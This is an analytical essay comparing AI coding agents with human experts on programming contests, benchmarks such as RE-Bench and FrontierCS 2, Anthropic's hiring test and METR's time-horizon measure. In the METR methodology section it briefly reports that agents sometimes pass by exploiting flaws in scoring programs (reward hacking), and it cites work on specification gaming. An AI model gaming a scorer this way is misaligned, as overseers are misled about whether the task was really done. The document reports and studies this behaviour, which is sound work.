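The ten-hour final is better evidence because one model faced the same people on the same problem throughout. The model led for most of the day until Dębiak overtook it near the end, so its crossover time against him was a little under ten hours on that problem. A year later, Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the score a new system had reached in two days. The crossover time would be longer still, because the system would keep working during those extra days. If taken at face value, these figures imply that the crossover time rose about tenfold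 or more in a year, but they rest on two problems and one expert's guess, so the true rate could be very different.

### How the machines search

Nearly all of these systems write many programs, test them and choose which to submit. The NVIDIA team's system for IOI 2026 worked in five rounds. In each of the first four, the model wrote 200 candidate programs per problem. The software around it discarded those that didn't compile, grouped the rest by similarity and submitted one from each of ten groups. The contest's grader returned a score for each subtask, and the model received those scores and three of the earlier programs before it wrote the next 200. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 candidates, along with test inputs and a scoring script that the software used to pick the final ten. In total, the model wrote up to 1,800 programs per problem, and the system submitted 50 of them.

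The team's results on the 2025 problems show how much the score depends on which attempts the system chooses. An earlier version of the model averaged 304 points with a single attempt at each problem. Taking the best of 200 attempts on every subtask gave 505, but identifying those attempts required already knowing their scores. When the system had to choose ten of the 200 itself, it scored 344. Four more rounds with feedback from the grader raised that to 502, making up almost all the points lost to poor selection. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where the only feedback is pass or fail, the extra rounds helped much less, raising the number of problems solved from 9.0 to 9.6.

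For the live contest, the team chose a weaker model because it was faster. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision reduced its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%, but let it write 3.7 times as much text per second. Few people could make that trade, because a contestant who wrote several times as many programs with a bit less care would soon run out of time to read them.

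Selection is easier in heuristic contests because AtCoder gives contestants a generator of practice inputs and a scoring program, so an agent can score every candidate without using up a submission. Imajuku and colleagues added the parts of ALE-Agent one at a time to see what each contributed. The basic version averaged 1167. Written advice on standard techniques raised that to 1264, and a wider search over many different candidates raised it to 1879. The wider search also increased the cost per problem from about $11 to $100. The same model in the general-purpose harness OpenHands scored 903, and its low costs suggest that it often stopped early.

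More recent models seem to need less of this machinery. Minaiev described OpenAI's entry in the 2026 algorithm final as a model with a small harness for using more computation. Vals AI runs each model in an ordinary coding agent, which can compile and test files but receives no scores and has to decide when it has finished. The two models with perfect scores achieved them in this setup.

### Whether the contests were fair

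Most complaints about fairness concern computing power. The NVIDIA team used up to 760 of the company's GB300 processors at once and warns in its paper that this was not an equal-resource comparison. ALE-Agent's four hours cost about $1,300, or $325 an hour, which is more than most engineers earn. Computing power was a serious objection to the results of 2025 and to NVIDIA's in August 2026. It is a much weaker objection to the October results at the IOI, because at the $5.31 per problem that Vals AI lists for Gemini 4 Argon, all six problems of an olympiad would cost about $32. The Decoder's report gives no cost for OpenAI's win at AtCoder, so that result can't be compared on an equal-cost basis.

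Submission limits matter less than they might seem to. The NVIDIA system planned its rounds around the full allowance of 50 submissions and gained a lot from the feedback, and a person would struggle to use the allowance so systematically. But two models scored 100% on the Vals AI tests, which allow no submissions during the attempt. In the heuristic finals, everyone had to wait five minutes between submissions. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), only the last submission counted, and the organisers scored it on inputs they hadn't used during the contest, so an entrant couldn't win by tuning a program to the live scoreboard.

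The schedule may have favoured the AI in that two-day final. AtCoder accepted no submissions between 10 pm and 8 am, and people have to sleep for most of that time. If OpenAI's system kept running overnight, it had up to ten more working hours than the human contestants. Tiredness was also a factor in the ten-hour final. Dębiak won it, though he had hardly slept over three days of competitions and said afterwards that he was "barely alive".

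OpenAI sponsored both finals in which it competed, as AtCoder (2025) announced before the first. A sponsor might influence the choice of problem or the terms of entry, but a program did the scoring, OpenAI's model lost the first final, and the organisers tried to pick a problem that favoured people for the second. They also offered 600,000 yen to anyone who finished first ahead of the AI. Other groups have since reported comparable results at the IOI, where OpenAI wasn't a sponsor. A bigger worry is that companies choose which contests to enter and which results to publicise. NVIDIA's run was unofficial and the IOI didn't supervise it. Unusually, Sakana AI's agent has a public contest history that includes its middling results.

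The human contestants differ in how closely they resemble professional engineers. IOI contestants are extraordinary teenagers, and few of them have worked as engineers. The AtCoder finalists are the right comparison for the limits of human skill at these problems. The wider field in the heuristic contests probably comes closest to professional work, since it includes people like Nochide who do optimisation for a living. Most of them compete without much help from AI, because AtCoder bans some uses of it in its regular heuristic contests. ALE-Agent entered by special permission. By contrast, an engineer at work in 2026 can usually use the same models that the agents run on.

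### What contests leave out

Contestants write their programs almost from scratch. In the Vals AI tests, the agent gets the problem statement, a stub to fill in and a few small supporting files, and it writes its answer in a single file. Because there is almost no existing code to understand, no one has the advantage that a maintainer normally has over a newcomer.

The problem statement also defines what counts as success. In the two-day final, OpenAI's system tried to raise its score under a scoring rule that stayed the same throughout. AtCoder's tasks resemble real ones in routing, scheduling and production planning, and a company with such a problem could plausibly use an agent like OpenAI's today. But a delivery firm would first have to decide what to measure, and that may be the harder part. The shortest route might send a driver past a school at closing time or leave the same customer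 until last every day, and the firm may not notice that it cares about this until it sees the plan.

Nobody has to maintain a contest program after the contest. When Imajuku and colleagues followed one model through a four-hour run, its file kept growing as its score rose. In a contest, the extra length doesn't matter as long as the program runs within the time limit. ALE-Agent's winning program included many small speed-ups that Sakana AI thought would take a person too long to write by hand. In a company's software, other engineers would have to understand each speed-up before they could safely change nearby code, and a reviewer might well reject some that gained only 1%.

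## The same task under different time budgets

The contest results don't clearly show whether the chess pattern holds for code. A better test is to give people and agents the same task, score both at several time budgets, and see where the lead changes. METR did this in 2024 and found the same reversal as in 1990s chess, with agents ahead at short budgets and people ahead at long ones. Agents have since improved a lot, and later tests have compared them with stronger human work, including the best entry from a large pool of job applicants and code that researchers published with their papers.

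### RE-Bench

METR's RE-Bench test has seven machine-learning engineering environments. In each, a person or an AI agent works on a piece of code under a time limit and gets a score for the result. METR put the scores on a common scale so it could average them and compare the averages at different time budgets.

When each side had two hours, the agents were well ahead of the human experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they were far ahead. The two sides would probably have tied with a time budget not much below eight hours, since the experts' lead at eight hours was small.

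METR let the human experts use language models, according to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, so RE-Bench compared a model working alone with a person who could ask a model for help. Without that help, the human scores would probably have been lower and the crossover time longer. METR also split the agents' time into many short runs and kept the best. An agent with a 32-hour budget therefore made many separate attempts, none of which could build on what another had learned.

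### Why people gained more from extra hours

People spend much of a short test finding out what the task is. Tristan Hume, who designed a programming test that Anthropic uses to hire engineers, reports in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that candidates typically spend half of their two hours reading and understanding the problem. An agent can read the same files in minutes. Suppose a person needs one hour to get started and an agent needs six minutes:

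| Time budget | Person's productive hours | Agent's productive hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 | 1.9 |
| 8 hours | 7 | 7.9 |
| 32 hours | 31 | 31.9 |

Raising the time budget from two hours to eight gives a person seven times as much productive time and an agent about four times as much. Raising it from eight hours to 32 gives both roughly four times as much. People's slow start can therefore explain much of why they caught up by eight hours, but very little of why they pulled so far ahead by 32.

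How the agents used their time better explains the later part. Suppose each run takes half an hour and the scores follow a bell curve. The best of four runs (two hours) is on average about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 (eight hours) about 1.8, and the best of 64 (32 hours) about 2.3. Each fourfold increase in time raises the expected best score by less than the one before. The bell curve also overstates the agent's gains, because no half-hour run will produce an idea that takes three hours to work out.

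Extra runs help even less if they all find the same thing. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a competition to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Two models from earlier in 2026, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, couldn't add any new ideas to the best existing program. They started from the previous best program instead and mostly made small adjustments. Most of their gains came from shortening training, which began at 10.5 passes through the data and ended between 9 and 9.75 in every run of both models. A hundred more runs would probably have landed in the same range. Anthropic's newer Fable introduced ideas missing from the starting program, so the flattening seen in 2024 isn't a fixed property of coding agents.

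### Anthropic's hiring test

Anthropic's hiring test has the most detailed public record of how an agent's score on one programming task changes with the time it is given. Candidates get a program for a simulated chip and have to make it run in as few clock cycles as possible. The starting program does one thing at a time. Candidates speed it up by using several of the chip's units at once and using instructions that handle many numbers together. Over 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024, and Anthropic has hired dozens of them.

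The first version of the test had a four-hour limit. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the job to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4 then did better than almost everyone. Hume used Opus 4 to find where it began to struggle, and started the second version from that point. According to Mintlify, a documentation site that covers the test, the starting program took 147,734 cycles in the first version and 18,532 in the second, so new candidates began with a program that was already about eight times faster. Hume also cut the limit to two hours because four-hour sessions were hard to schedule.

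The second version of the test lasted until Claude Opus 4.5. In an ordinary session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded that the chip's memory could not supply data any faster. Most people conclude the same, but there is a workaround, which the model found after Hume told it what cycle count was achievable. At two hours, it had matched the best score any candidate had reached in that time.

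The hint makes this less than a clean win. Hume gave the model a number and not a method, but someone who knows that a better answer exists has a strong reason to keep looking. Hume then ran the model more rigorously in an internal harness built for using a lot of test-time compute, where it beat the human scores within two hours and kept improving:

| Model and setup | Time | Clock cycles (fewer is better) |
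|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, test-time compute harness | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session | About 2 hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, test-time compute harness | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, same harness | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved harness | Many hours | 1,363 |

The best two-hour human score was also about 1,790, from an engineer who had used Claude 4 heavily, which Anthropic allows. Opus 4.5 therefore matched the best of hundreds of applicants at two hours, and was clearly ahead of most of them.

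People without a time limit did better still. When Anthropic released the original test to the public in January 2026, the fastest human solution was well ahead of Claude's best at any time budget. Some of the strongest candidates had written small compilers, which rearrange the instructions automatically. Writing a compiler makes little sense with only two hours, but it can be worthwhile over a week because it makes every later idea quicker to try.

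In the same harness, Opus 4.5 went from 1,579 cycles at two hours to 1,487 at 11.5 hours. That is a 6% reduction over two and a half doublings of the time, or roughly 2.4% per doubling. Human solutions went from 1,790 cycles at two hours to fewer than 1,363, but Hume doesn't say how long the fastest one took. If it took 40 hours, which is a guess, the human improvement was at least 6% per doubling, and the two curves would have crossed at 18 hours or sooner. The human solutions probably came from different people, so they don't show how one engineer improves with more time.

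A better harness can also matter as much as a longer run. With Anthropic's improved harness, Opus 4.5 went from 1,487 cycles to 1,363, a bigger drop than it had made between 2 hours and 11.5 hours. Some of that drop may be due to a longer run, since Hume gives the time only as "many hours". Opus 4.5 has been superseded several times since January, so humans may no longer lead when time is unlimited.

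Hume's attempts to replace the test show that the crossover time depends on how familiar the task is. The first replacement involved rearranging data in a chip's memory, a problem Hume had found hard in real work. Opus 4.5 solved it when given a larger thinking budget, probably because engineers on many platforms have struggled with the same problem and written about it. The second replacement used puzzles with a tiny, odd set of instructions, modelled on a series of programming games. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried, and Hume's colleagues could beat it on the full set. People therefore did better than the model on these puzzles at a time limit where the model had done better on more ordinary work. Hume regrets that the puzzles are less realistic. Most paid programming is much more like the original test, so the puzzle results are a weaker guide to how people and models compare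 on it.

### METR's results in late 2026

In 2024, METR found that people outperformed AI at longer time budgets, but by November 2026 it no longer found that lead. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. People may still do better on some tasks, and the finding doesn't directly give a crossover time, which would require comparing people and models at several time budgets on each task.

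METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), another pilot study from that month, did produce curves over time, though for people working with agents. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further on new data). The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so it was about 1.8 times as fast.

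Only active human time counted towards the eight hours, so a participant could leave the agent running during lunch without using up any of them. This measure suits an employer who cares mainly about wages, but a contest counts all elapsed time. The study also had no group working without AI, so it can show that a newer model makes the same people faster, but not how much of the result came from the people.

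### FrontierCS 2

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, compares agents with much more carefully developed human work. For 47 of the 48 tasks, the team took the code released with a research paper and deleted only the part that made up the paper's contribution. An agent then had five hours to write a replacement that beat the original. These tasks cover fields such as databases, security and robotics. The remaining task is an original code-breaking challenge.

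The agent can submit any number of versions. After each one, a separate program reports a score on a set of practice workloads and how many of them meet each target. At the end, the agent must choose one version, which the program grades on a final set that includes cases the agent has never seen. The agent has no internet access and can't download the authors' code. It may still know the idea behind that code, since some of the papers are several years old and were probably in its training data.

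A version passes only if it meets the target on every measure and every workload, and the targets come from the original code's results. One task is to speed up a model that generates video. The new code must take at most 96% of the original's time and keep three measures of picture quality within narrow margins. A version with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of ten such conditions would pass only about 60% of the time.

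Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 28 of 48 tasks. Mang and colleagues tested 12 agents, and all of them failed the same 16 tasks. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports a later leaderboard of 20 models, with two versions of Gemini 4 close behind at 26 passes each. Each agent in the original evaluation ran each task only once, so a gap of two passes means little. If the 48 tasks were a random sample of such problems, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5's 58% pass rate would be about 44% to 72%.

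The pass rate may understate how good the agents' code was. Most of the runs that beat the original on the overall score still failed because they missed at least one target. GPT-6 Astra's attempt at the video task was faster than the original code on every clip and had better average picture quality, but it missed the quality target on two clips. An engineer with that result would probably be pleased and spend another day on those two clips.

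But some passes make the agents look better than they are. One task involved a circuit that decides which data packet a network switch sends next. Opus 5.5 passed by moving all the circuit's counters out of memory and into registers, which are faster but take up more of the chip. Its circuit was the largest of the three that passed, and it can't handle queues as large as the original was designed for. The task was scored on speed and not size, so this was a sensible way to pass, but it doesn't show that the researchers would have preferred the agent's design.

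Some of the improvements were original. In another task, a client looks up a database entry without revealing which one it wants. In the paper's design, the server sends back one check value for every group of entries, though the client needs only one of them, because asking for that one would reveal something about the previous lookup. A model called Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced all these values with two checksums, a method some disk arrays use to recover when two disks fail. Faisal reports that this made lookups 27% smaller. Faisal also says the agents rebuilt known contributions without inventing anything, which is fair for the benchmark as a whole but understates this result.

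The five-hour limit applies only to the agents. The researchers probably spent months on their papers, and much of that time went into finding a problem worth solving, trying ideas that failed and building the surrounding code that the agent inherits. FrontierCS 2 therefore doesn't establish a crossover time, but it shows that five hours is often enough for an agent to improve on finished expert work once someone has identified the part to improve and written a program to score it.

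Mang and colleagues also estimate how the agents would rank under different limits on cost per run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads at the smallest budgets, though that depends on how they price its tokens, and Opus 5.5 leads at the largest. If a run is still going when it reaches the limit, they count it as having submitted nothing. An agent that had a winning version after $10 and spent another $15 polishing it would get no credit at a $10 limit. These estimates may therefore underrate what a slow, expensive agent could do if its user told it to finish early.

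### How strong the human side was

People are much more expensive to test than agents. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Testers therefore tend to have only a few people attempt each task, and the best result from so few people is weak evidence of what the best engineers in the profession can do.

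Having more attempts can also put one competitor first when all are equally skilled. If an agent gets ten attempts and two equally skilled people get one each, the agent would have the best result 83% of the time. RE-Bench kept the best of many agent runs, which favoured the agents and makes the human lead at 32 hours more impressive. Selection can't explain the FrontierCS 2 result in the same way, because each agent had one run per task and had to choose its own final version.

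Motivation also affects how well people perform, especially on long tasks. METR reused RE-Bench as one of three task sets in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that METR gives little weight to how reliably people finished its tasks, because the participants had weak incentives to complete the long ones. Someone paid to spend a day on a stranger's problem may give up sooner than its owner would. Anthropic's candidates had a job at stake, and Hume reports that many of them worked past the four-hour limit because they were enjoying themselves. Their scores are probably closer than those of METR's participants to what good engineers can do.

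Published code has a different weakness as a human baseline. Researchers usually stop improving a program when it is good enough to support the paper. They may care more about showing that an idea works, or keeping the code readable, than about making the program 4% faster. Many of them could probably have beaten their own program with another week's work if they had known that someone would later score it on these exact workloads.

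The NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows how much harder it is to beat work that people have kept improving. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times faster. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had a model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, most of it spent on failed ideas. A 33-fold speed-up equals about 350 successive gains of 1%, so at that rate the full speed-up would have taken about 5,600 hours. The early gains were probably easier, so the true figure may be lower.

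METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, each 1% gain would cost about $2,500 in human labor, so $10,000 should buy about 4%. An agent that spends the full sum and gains less has done worse than people would for the same money, even if it finished in a fraction of the time. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. Still, the results differ greatly from those on FrontierCS 2, where agents often beat code that one research group had finished with. Here they struggled to add much to a program that many people had spent years trying to speed up.

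### How much depends on fast feedback

All of these tasks have a program that measures the result, usually quickly, which suits agents because they can use their speed to run many experiments. Suppose an agent can write a change in two minutes and a person needs 40. If measuring the effect takes one minute, the agent can run about 14 experiments for each of the person's. If measuring takes five hours, because the change has to run on a large system overnight or wait for customers to react, the agent's advantage shrinks to about 1.1 experiments for each of the person's.

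Developers also train models on work that a program can score. Such training is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, and METR found models weaker on tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. An optimisation task with a scoring program is therefore close to the best case for an agent, and the agent's crossover time is probably longer there than on most of an engineer's other work.

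Performance engineering is changing in this direction. Hume says that Anthropic's engineers still have plenty to do, but that their work has shifted toward difficult debugging, designing systems, working out how to check that they are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. These skills are hard to test objectively in two hours, which is partly why Hume ended up using puzzles to assess job candidates.

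## Task length as a yardstick

Testing people and agents at several time budgets is expensive, and the results apply only to the tasks in the test. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people, and reports a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR expects a model with a two-hour time horizon to complete about half of the software tasks that take people two hours. Once METR has human times for its tasks, it can add a new model without timing anyone again. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) mentions that the New York Times has compared the graph of these horizons to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

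### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks. The suite it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Of these, 66 are single steps that take seconds, 157 come from a collection called HCAST that covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and five come from RE-Bench. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure.

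METR then times skilled contractors as they attempt the tasks, typically with about four attempts per task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow attempt affects the result less than it would affect an ordinary average. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is five. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

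Next, METR runs the agent on every task, usually six or eight times, within limits on tokens and time. Agents sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, which is called reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before the results count.

The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian write the relationship in a form equivalent to this:

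p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h is the model's time horizon. log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of times t has to double to reach h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which changes the value of β but not the curve.

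Suppose a model has a horizon of 10 hours and a β of 0.6:

| Human time for the task | Doublings below the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.3 | 88% |
| 2 hours | 2.3 | 80% |
| 5 hours | 1 | 65% |
| 10 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 20 hours | −1 | 35% |
| 40 hours | −2 | 23% |

An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one. The curve reaches those odds where β times the number of doublings equals ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, and halving 10 hours 2.3 times gives an 80% horizon of about 2 hours. The same calculation for 99% success gives about three minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. Still, the example shows why a long 50% horizon is little help to someone who needs the work done right the first time.

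The gap can be wider for real models. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon.

A model with a 50% success rate may succeed at some tasks every time and fail at others every time. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts help only with the mixed third. If GPT-5 has even odds on those tasks, five attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct one would raise overall success from 50% to about 66%, compared with 97% if it had even odds on every task.

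### Running time and crossover time

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the agent works. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up fewer things. An agent might finish a 12-hour task in an afternoon. It might also run for 30 hours and fail at a one-hour task, so a company's announcement that its agent worked through the night isn't evidence of a long horizon.

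A time horizon also differs from a crossover time, because human completion times only set the lengths of the tasks, and people don't compete with the agent on score. The two can differ a lot. On RE-Bench in 2024, the crossover was probably a little under eight hours, but the longest horizon METR reported in March 2025 was only about an hour.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes an intermediate measure: the task length at which a model's success curve crosses one fitted to the success rates of METR's human contractors. People fail at long tasks too, so a model that completes 45% of them may already be more reliable than the people METR tested. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027. The human curve is the weak part of the method because the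 contractors had little incentive to finish long tasks.

### From one hour to 27

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the method in March 2025 with a suite of 170 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at about an hour (95% confidence interval: 28 to 94 minutes). Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the test suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The best model in that release, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. The new suite changed the estimates for older models. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These changes made progress since 2023 look faster, with the horizon doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR thinks the added tasks probably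 came from a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February. METR first estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours, as Aigazine reported, and lowered this to about 12 hours in March after correcting a mistake in the curve fitting. The 95% interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few tasks that the model couldn't do, so METR had little evidence of where its limit was. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

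METR replaced the measurement in November. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half eight-hour days, though some press reports call it a work week. The update also includes more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

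The old and new figures are not fully consistent. The rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is 1.2 doublings in nine months, or one every eight months, less than half the speed that Kinniment and colleagues report. But the two figures come from different tasks, and the 12-hour figure was probably too high, for reasons METR pointed out in March. The discrepancy is smaller over a longer period. The rise from one hour in March 2025 to 27 in November 2026 is 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months.

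### How reliable the human times are

METR says its task times are probably longer than an expert would need in their ordinary job, because its contractors are new to the code they work on. The clearest evidence comes from issues in METR's own software that METR gave to both contractors and the engineers who maintain the software. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. If the same ratio held for the longest tasks in the November update, a maintainer would need 1.5 to 5.4 hours for a 27-hour task. METR also watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

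METR's answer is that a horizon describes what a new hire or freelancer could do, not someone who already knows the project.

Witkin also objects to how METR found and paid the contractors for HCAST. Most came through METR employees' professional networks. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slower work earned more, but it also paid bonuses for finishing and for being the fastest to finish. As Witkin describes it, the speed bonus equals the hourly rate times the average time spent on the task, or $320 for a four-hour task at $80 an hour. A contractor who worked an extra hour on that task would be paid another $80, and could expect to earn more overall unless the delay cut their chance of being fastest by more than 25 percentage points. Contractors who were unlikely to win the bonus anyway did have an incentive to work slowly, though this doesn't show that they did.

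Human completion times are least reliable for the longest tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. In a March 2026 note, METR found that 80% of individual human attempts were within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. Errors of this size make the longest tasks look longer than they are. If several tasks take ten hours and someone estimates one of them at 25, that task ends up at the top of the scale, and a model that solves it gets credit for a 25-hour task.

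Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose one contractor finishes a task in four hours and two others give up after eight. METR records four hours, though the task would clearly take a typical contractor longer. METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the failed attempts, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

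These errors partly cancel out, but are unlikely to cancel exactly. ErnestScribbler also tested how horizons would change if the human times were all off in the same direction, by as much as individual people differ from each other. Horizons moved up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

### How much depends on the curve

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on very short tasks affect the estimate for very long ones. The formula predicts near-certain success on a ten-second task for any strong model. Real models occasionally fail such tasks, and the fit can account for those failures only by making the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve beyond that point.

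METR demonstrated the problem by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon almost doubled. The March note includes several other changes to the analysis, all of which also lowered the 50% figure:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 11 h 59 min |
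| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Unpublished tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All of these are within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last is almost at the bottom. METR stresses that the noise adjustment is very uncertain, and considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of error than the choice of curve.

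Witkin also complains that models may have seen solutions during training. He estimates that about a third of the HCAST tasks in the original suite had public solutions. METR found that removing the tasks it had published changed the 50% horizon by no more than 10% for most models. Opus 4.6 was the exception, mostly because it did well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just strong at optimisation. Removing the published tasks addresses only part of Witkin's complaint, since a solution can be online even if METR never published the task.

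A more flexible curve might fit better. METR conceded in January 2026 that its 50% and 80% horizons aren't fully independent estimates, and that improvement on the hardest tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. It had kept the simple curve partly so that people would understand the method. Nguyen and Fithian have since fitted a flexible curve to 26 models, using the same shape for all of them, and it predicted held-out results better than the simple curve.

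Their curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for a model than a two-minute one. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, so part of the growth over the next two years was in this easy stretch. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human time, so the recent growth is harder to attribute to the shape of the curve.

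Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. Human time is a real unit, but a model whose horizon doubles isn't twice as capable in any other sense. The horizon still has an advantage over an ordinary benchmark score, because an employer knows what two hours of a contractor's time is worth.

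### Whether the trend holds up

The doubling time is much better established than the horizons themselves. It changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis that ErnestScribbler tried, as expected if the errors are similar at all task lengths. If every task time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same.

METR relies on this argument when it says that its long-range forecast would hold even if the measurements were off by a factor of ten. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, so correcting it would delay any forecast date by about a year at the rate in the November update.

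Witkin replies that the errors probably aren't the same at all lengths. A specialist can't be much faster than anyone else at a one-minute task, but might do a ten-hour task in one hour. The range from one minute to ten hours, a factor of 600, would then be a factor of 60 for specialists, or 5.9 doublings instead of 9.2. Growth would still be exponential, but the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 5.6. ErnestScribbler raises a possible bias in the other direction. If METR assigned stronger contractors to the harder tasks, those tasks look too short, and horizons have been growing faster than the graph shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

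*How to game the METR plot* argues that the method almost produces the trend by itself. There are so few long tasks that solving one more can lengthen a model's horizon considerably, and METR tends to test models that it expects to set a record. The objection is reasonable for any single point on the graph, but it is weaker against the whole trend. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the fitting doesn't use release dates, so a logistic curve can't make models come out at regular intervals, even if it can exaggerate the difference between two of them.

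Extending the trend into the future is riskier. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to the data and finds that their estimates are similar for the past but very different for the future. METR says that an exponential fits the period up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, but notes that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential.

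### Clean tasks

Perhaps the most important limitation is that METR's tasks are easier to handle than real work in several ways, which the 2025 paper lists. A program has to be able to score them, which limits how open-ended they can be. They involve no other people or agents, few of them penalize a single mistake, and the environment changes only when the agent changes it.

METR scored the longer tasks on 16 such factors, which it called messiness. Witkin notes that no model METR tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. Those models are long out of date, but the comparison still matters because two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, and METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

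METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs, or even do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. It expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are far longer than those OpenAI and Google report for their own work.

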